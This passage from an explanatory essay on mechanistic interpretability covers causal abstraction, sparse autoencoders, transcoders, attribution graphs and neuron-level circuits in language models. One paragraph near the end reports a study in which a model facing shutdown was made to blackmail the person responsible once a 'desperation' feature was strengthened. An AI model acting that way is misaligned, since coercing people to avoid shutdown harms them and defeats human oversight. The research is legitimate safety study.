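A single match is weak evidence, however. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so copying the sum of any two source numbers gives the answer 12. The source (2, 4, 7) is better because each hypothesis about L predicts a different answer.

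| What the network uses L for | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions whose result the high-level model predicts ÷ interventions tried

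With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If every pair matches for s, and the same holds for the location that stores z, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. A probe is a small model trained to read certain information from a network's activations, and it may succeed even if the network never uses that information. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which this happens.

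Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. For example, one neuron might hold s + z and another s − z. Neither equals s, but half their sum does. To change s from 3 to 9 while z stays at 3, a researcher would convert the two activations into s and z, change s, and convert back. The activations would go from 6 and 0 to 12 and 6. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a suitable conversion.

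The addition example was less tidy in a real language model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They could locate x, y and z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y fitted only partly, though better than the other two pairs, probably because this kind of model can use x when processing y, but not z, which comes later. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, which shows only that the researchers were copying enough of the activations to carry everything the output depended on.

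So a network can solve a simple task perfectly even when the obvious intermediate step doesn't perfectly fit any of its layers. Pîslar and colleagues responded by matching different inputs to different high-level models and leaving some inputs without any. This let them explain more inputs at each level of accuracy, but they still had to give up some accuracy to explain more inputs.

### When every algorithm fits

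Causal abstraction depends on how much freedom researchers have in choosing the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- One could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as with pieces of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
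- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under the theorem, a network that adds can count as using any method of addition, but not as multiplying, because the algorithm and the network must give the same answers. Informally, the theorem holds because the activations at each layer identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore act as a lookup table that matches each combination of base and source inputs to activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

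Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their high-level model had one inner variable, which recorded whether the second sentence starts with the first or the second of the two names. They tested Pythia models, which are small language models released for research, with 31 million to 410 million weights. They used flexible maps and reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can.

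A smaller network gave a similar result. Its task was to say whether two statements, "the first pair of items match" and "the second pair match", are both true or both false. With the most flexible map, accuracy exceeded 80% even before training. Flexible maps still failed for an algorithm that copied the first item and computed the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, which the authors attribute to a map that was still too small.

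The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that almost any physical object runs almost any program if "running a program" is defined loosely enough. The usual reply was to require the object's parts to have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Sutter and colleagues show that this requirement isn't enough if we can define the parts however we like.

### Many explanations for one behavior

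Even without such elaborate maps, one behavior can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 interpretations in total. The researchers also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations were incompatible with one another,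 because they named different algorithms or put the same one in different places.

As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for the simplest circuit still left more than one.

XOR has only four inputs apart from the noise added in training, so there are few cases where rival explanations could give different results. The number of explanations fell when networks had to learn several logic gates at once, but there was no clear further drop after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't fully search a large network, so it isn't known how many explanations a language model's behavior would have.

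*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains one source of the problem with a much smaller example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does an equally simple circuit with only B.

An intervention can show which circuit is correct. Suppose X is 0 and we set A to 1. The output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both A and B predicts every result. This example is easy because we know where the two paths are. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the possible circuits.

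### Dead salmon

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the task. The scan measured so many small regions that signals in some matched the task by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings from neural networks with random weights. Probes can read grammatical information from them, sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful, and maps of which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output can still look sensible after its weights are randomized.

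The paper proposes repeating each analysis on randomized copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + randomized copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + randomized copies tried)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. A low value means that random networks rarely produce such a good result.

Comparing a network with randomized copies of itself has undermined some impressive findings. At every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on randomized copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, they did better than those on the copies only at the middle layers.

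The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since words already carry much of it and it can survive random layers. Comparison with random networks measures what training added, which isn't always what researchers want to know. In a test on the locations of places, the Pythia model with 160 million weights did pass. A probe could partly read latitude and longitude from the lists of numbers that represent place names before the first layer. Random layers made this information harder to read, and by the final layers it was clearly easier to read from the trained model than from the random ones.

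### Making the tests harder to pass

One response to the theorem about alignment maps is to allow only simple ones. Most researchers use linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. This choice has some justification, because neurons also begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a later layer can easily use information stored this way. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, scores from linear maps tracked the largest Pythia model's progress during training fairly closely, while the most flexible maps gave near-perfect scores from the start.

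But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can add something the network lacks. They could also miss real structure. For instance, some small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction, and no linear map can separate the two.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the loose definition of running an algorithm, but don't think meeting it guarantees a good explanation. We can use even a contorted map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but we usually want an explanation to cover more than the cases already examined. They imagine a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the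 child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same method should also work for arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too general.

The flexible maps also did poorly on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorized facts about particular names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

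These safeguards deal with different problems, so it makes sense to use them together. If a simple map scores far better on the trained network than on randomized copies, and still does so with new names, the explanation's success is unlikely to be due to the map or to chance. A rival explanation might still do equally well. To choose between them, researchers need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, as with the source (2, 4, 7).

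### One true decomposition or several?

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that a behavior has more than one explanation. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers often assume, without good reason, that a network has one correct division into parts. They think this assumption makes some findings look more troubling than they are. For instance, sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into coarser or finer parts, which is a failure only if one division must be the true one.

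Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes call for different descriptions, which may cut across each other. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level of life. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behavior and intervene.

The purpose affects the detail test. In the grid network, the tenfold increase in the "left" and "right" activations matters to someone interested in the agent's route, but not to someone interested only in where it stops. Dennett went further in *Real Patterns*. He thought that two observers might find different patterns in the same noisy data, each making different errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which pattern was right.

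Even under pluralism, some descriptions conflict. Descriptions of the agent as a coin collector and as a set of subtractions are compatible because they answer different questions. But the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are incompatible, because they predict different outputs when someone sets A to 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, but that once they have chosen, which explanations do best is a matter of fact, even if several tie.

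Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and comparing it with the levels next to it. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to some property can check whether the rest of the layer also carries information about that property. In one part of the brain, neuroscientists could read details of a task from a population of cells even after excluding the cells that individually responded to those details. Researchers can also ask what stays the same when a network changes. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm remains fairly consistent over training and across models of different sizes, while the components that implement it change. In those cases, a description of the algorithm lets researchers predict more than a list of the components does.

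## Do features and circuits form a level between neurons and algorithms?

Neuroscientists also need descriptions that fall between the single cell and the behaving animal. Dean (2017), in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation*, calls such a description a mesoscale model and compares it to the equations for moving fluids, which describe a level between individual molecules and the lift on a wing. Dean says a mesoscale model should use a brain's wiring and the activity of cells near the senses to predict the activity of other cells, ideally all the way to those that drive the muscles. It should also reflect the brain's organization, because a model that got only the outputs right wouldn't explain what happens in between.

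Features and the circuits they form are the best-developed candidates for a level between a neural network's neurons and its algorithms. A feature is an internal unit that researchers take to stand for something, such as a curve in an image or the state of Texas. It may be a single neuron or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. Proponents hope that features have clearer meanings than neurons, and that the connections between features will reveal the algorithms a network uses.

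### From neurons to features

The idea grew out of work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and modeled them on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

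Olah and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from small circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron detected cars by responding to windows in the upper part of an image patch and wheels in the lower part. The researchers also worked out from the weights how other neurons detected curves, then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand. The new detectors responded much as the originals did.

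Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings.

In the layer after the car detector, the network spread its car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that polysemantic neurons exist because superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, provided that the features rarely occur together.

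An invented example with two neurons and three features shows why that condition matters. Suppose the features have these directions, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  dog = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only a car is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A later neuron can detect a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for car and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the negative values into zero. But if a cat and a car are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives only 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for car. Thousands of neurons leave room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another, but the network still works better when few features are present at once.

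Superposition became the main reason to study directions instead of neurons, a choice that some researchers now dispute. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) suspects that it also hides larger structures in language models. He describes features and circuits as the "microscopic" scale and asks whether networks also have something like a heart, a respiratory system or brain regions. Image classifiers offered some hints that they do. Their features often come in families, such as detectors for the same curve at different angles, and when a network has separate branches, related neurons tend to gather in the same one. In Olah's terms, an intermediate level of description would start above circuits, and features would be closer to cells than to organs.

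### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If only a few features are present at a time, it should be possible to recover their directions from a large collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed list of numbers (the bias), each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. Strengths can't be negative, and most should be zero. The autoencoder calculates them with a layer of its own neurons, then adds up the directions to produce a rebuilt list, x̂. Training adjusts the autoencoder to lower a two-part loss:

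loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second part penalizes using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the size of that penalty. In the two-neuron example, the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for cat, car and dog produce the same activations as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first set, which doesn't include dog.

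Nobody specifies what the directions should mean. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading text that activates it strongly. But they choose λ and the size of the dictionary, and both affect which features they find.

### From features to an attribution graph

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, explain that it is hard to build circuits from sparse autoencoders because each feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own ReLU or similar function. Tracing all of these produces circuits too large to understand. The researchers instead used a transcoder, which imitates what a whole block of neurons does to its input, using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once.

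Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, extended this approach in *Circuit Tracing*. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Their cross-layer transcoder replaces these blocks with features. Each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks. Its training also balances accuracy against the number of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token.

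Swapping the transcoder into the original network gives a replacement model that runs from input to output, much as Dean wanted from a mesoscale model. The best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, they make the replacement match exactly. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, from the original model's run. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

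edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum over every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. All the edges into t, including those from error nodes and input tokens, add up to the input that determines whether t becomes active. To use invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other edges into "say Austin" total 1, its input is 3.

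The result is an attribution graph, in which edges connect features and other nodes in paths leading to the model's prediction of the next token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that matter least to that prediction. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. One score measures how much of the influence in the graph comes from identified sources. For one prompt about an acronym, it was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

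Researchers then group related features by hand. In another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one node. They tried automatic grouping, but no approach covered all the cases they needed. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since collaborated to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring features.

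### Two circuits in a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state first or memorized the answer.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, these activated features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" without going through the Texas features, so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

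The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They finalized their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects.

| Change | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens; "say a capital" barely changes | Names the capital of another state |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Gives something other than a capital |
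| Replace "Texas" with "California" | California features now feed the last step | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. This swap is similar to the interchange interventions used to test causal abstractions, and it is the strongest evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. If the answer had depended only on the shortcut from Dallas, changing the state should not have produced Sacramento. Swapping in places that weren't US states took a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fitted the circuit less naturally.

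In the second case, the model had to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end, since language models produce one token at a time.

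Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Changing features for planned words at other positions did not have this effect. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The researchers then added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After they added "rabbit", one of the lines they show ended in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

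The planned word is a small piece of goal-relevant structure. Like the target in the grid network, it affects the endpoint, and the model adjusts the steps leading there. But it lasts for only one line. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

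### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention is the largest gap in principle, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", and leaves out the more interesting question of how an attention head found the name. The head uses the same algorithm as the "Dursley" circuit, one of the best-understood algorithms in language models.

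The graph for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended had the same gap. It traced the model's answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct.

Error nodes can also hide the important steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software with some of the letters scrambled, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

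Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why a model invents a fact about someone whose name it recognizes, researchers need to know why those features are off. They can find these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but they have to guess what to compare.

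These gaps affect any search for a model's goals. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss computations that matter for safety, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that a model has none.

### One prompt or the whole model?

An attribution graph describes how a model reached one token on one prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods for finding circuits share this limit, and that it remains hard to summarize the computations behind behavior that spans many tokens. Goals are usually visible only in that kind of behavior.

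For a description of the whole model, researchers need connections that don't depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoder circuits separate neatly into a part that varies with the input and a part that doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the fixed part as a "virtual weight", V, between each pair of features. But millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together. The researchers call this interference and reduce it by adjusting each weight:

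adjusted weight = V × average of (aₛ × aₜ) ÷ average of aₜ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, averaged over many texts. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes much of the interference, but it can also remove real connections. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so their connection also gets a weight of zero.

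The adjusted weights made some connections easier to interpret. Restricting the search to addition problems also helped. It showed, for example, that features promoting numbers that end in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Outside such narrow areas, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found the connections hard to understand.

The evidence on how far a circuit generalizes across prompts is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the circuit's shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. This suggests that the languages share this step, even though their graphs differ.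 But the researchers had to set the replacement features to six times their normal activation, which put the model in an unusual state.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how relying on one prompt can mislead. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already examined many such prompts and found neurons that favor later years across a wide range of starting years. Some of Goodfire's features were much narrower. One contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it was 1711.

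Seen alone, those features make the model appear to use a lookup table instead of comparing numbers, the same distinction that mattered for the two grid networks. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might produce a cleaner circuit. The transcoder might also be dividing a general comparison into special cases that the original network doesn't have.

### Using connections to tell features apart

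Researchers can use circuits to understand what a feature does, as well as using features to understand circuits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to text about green and promote words related to it. Both are active when a Claude model reads "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing the first leaves the answer unchanged, but suppressing the second changes it from "Green" to "Red".

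The two features' connections to later features explain the difference. The first mostly connects to features for the codes that represent colors on computers, and the second connects to features for naming colors. The researchers therefore predicted that the first would matter for a question about the code for green. When they suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

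They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored it as follows:

score = (rank given to the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average score |
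|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The researchers chose these cases because the features looked alike, and the usual descriptions did little better than guessing on them. Information about connections helped modestly. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. Still, it fits McClamrock's point that a carburetor valve's function depends on where it sits. The text that activates a feature shows what the feature responds to, but its place in the circuit is better evidence of what it does.

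The researchers also tried the method in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several of its features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the other candidates had no effect. Someone looking for goal-relevant features by label alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

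### What kind of level could they form?

The prediction test gives features some of their best support. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature label that came from arithmetic correctly predicted behavior in a very different kind of text. The feature is active when the model adds 36 and 59, and it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

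Other features are too narrow to be useful in this way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Larger transcoders tended to produce even narrower features. Describing the model in terms of features this narrow misses a simple pattern in its behavior, which is one of the two failures McClamrock warns about.

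On the intervention test, the graphs are more reliable for large effects and nearby layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence predicted by the graph with the effect of removing the earlier feature across many pairs of features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. But when they made the same interventions in the replacement and the original, the differences between the results grew considerably over later layers. Some internal checks couldn't fail because the method holds part of the network fixed in a way that guarantees agreement with the graph, so changes to the model's answer are better evidence.

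Even those answers don't always match what the circuit appears to compute. In the addition problem, one path estimates the size of the total and another computes its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have changed the answer to 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91.

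Whether a graph's groups pass the detail test depends on the prompt. Combining the three "Digital" features was reasonable for an acronym, but it wouldn't be for a question about capitalization. The two "green" features can't be combined even for the question about grass. The transcoder can also remove steps that may matter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer had features for the city and for Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

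GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer's block, while Goodfire's transcoder had 49,152 features for each layer, sixteen times as many. Because there are more features than neurons, and each neuron can contribute to many features, the features can't be larger parts built from separate groups of neurons. Moving from neurons to features is therefore more like moving from machine code to assembly language, which may make the parts' functions clearer without making the parts larger.

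Circuits describe something larger than a single feature, especially after researchers group their features. In the Dallas case, the grouped graph describes "find the state, then find its capital", plus a shortcut. This is an answer to Marr's algorithmic question, where the features are the representations and the edges are the steps. It is at a level of organization between neurons and the whole model, which McClamrock's reading of Marr allows, but it doesn't add a new kind of question to Marr's.

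The evidence for that level is still limited to particular cases, because researchers group features by hand, often for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues think future methods will need to represent concepts at several levels of detail at once, so that "say 'during'" and its narrower versions can both appear. Newer sparse autoencoders try to do this by learning coarse and fine features together. If they succeed, researchers will be able to check whether the same groups recur across prompts, instead of choosing new ones for each graph.

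## Are features anything over and above neurons?

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders and transcoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In 2026 several groups went back to neurons with better tools and found many of them quite interpretable. If they are right, features may just be neurons rather than a separate level of description.

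This is hard to settle because "feature" can refer either to part of a network, such as a neuron or a direction, or to what that part stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues draw on a 2024 paper in which Iwan Williams argues that researchers conflate the two meanings. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the unit that carries it, from its content. A model could represent Texas with one neuron or with forty, and the content would be Texas in both cases.

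### Features change with the dictionary

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many it has room for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early example involving base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

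Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could be the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit is made of others).

To test for completeness, they trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small and copied features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some copied features made the rebuilt activations worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same thing, while others improved them by adding something new. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features included one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in a dictionary of 768. On text that activated this feature, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

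To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, which rewrote each direction as a sum of, on average, about four simpler ones. The pieces of an "Einstein" feature included science, famous people, astronomy, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns are only approximate.

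Training may produce such compounds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary of six features represents a blue square with both directions, each at strength 1, so the autoencoder's penalty is 2λ. A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination. Its "blue square" direction also has length 1 and needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The larger dictionary scores better by adding features that the network doesn't have.

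Explanatory pluralism can accommodate much of this, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary to fit the task. Differences that serve no purpose are harder to accommodate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) cite a finding that sparse autoencoders learn mostly different features when only their random starting weights differ.

Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who examines the same network finds the same ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) takes no side on whether neurons or features are the better unit, but it lists the advantages of reading neurons directly: it requires no second model, researchers can remove the neurons they name, and they can repeat the reading on a later version of the network.

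### Why a network might favor neurons

The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is a better reason to take neurons seriously than the fact that everyone finds the same ones. That agreement doesn't make neurons meaningful, because we could describe a layer's activations along any set of axes.

The effect of ReLU depends on which axes it acts along. Suppose the weighted sums in two neurons are 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same pair of sums becomes 1.41 and 0. ReLU doesn't change these numbers, so turning the axes back gives 1 and −1. Because the axes matter, training can favor networks whose useful distinctions line up with neurons. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such axes, at least in principle, because layers only add to it. In many models, we could rotate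 the whole stream and adjust the weights around it to match without changing any output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think earlier comparisons between neurons and features missed this advantage because they treated the numbers in each block's output to the residual stream as its neurons. After the nonlinear function, the block multiplies its neurons' activations by more weights to produce that output, which mixes the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller.

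They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" instead of "do". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's influence on the choice of verb. They then kept the most influential neurons, set the others to their average activations, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb on 40 new pairs:

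faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons kept) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons kept)

Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features under a common method of estimating influence, but a newer method eliminated the difference.

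Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, they could usually make the model name the state instead of its capital by changing a single neuron. But they chose and grouped the neurons by hand, as researchers do with features. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

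### How many neurons have one job?

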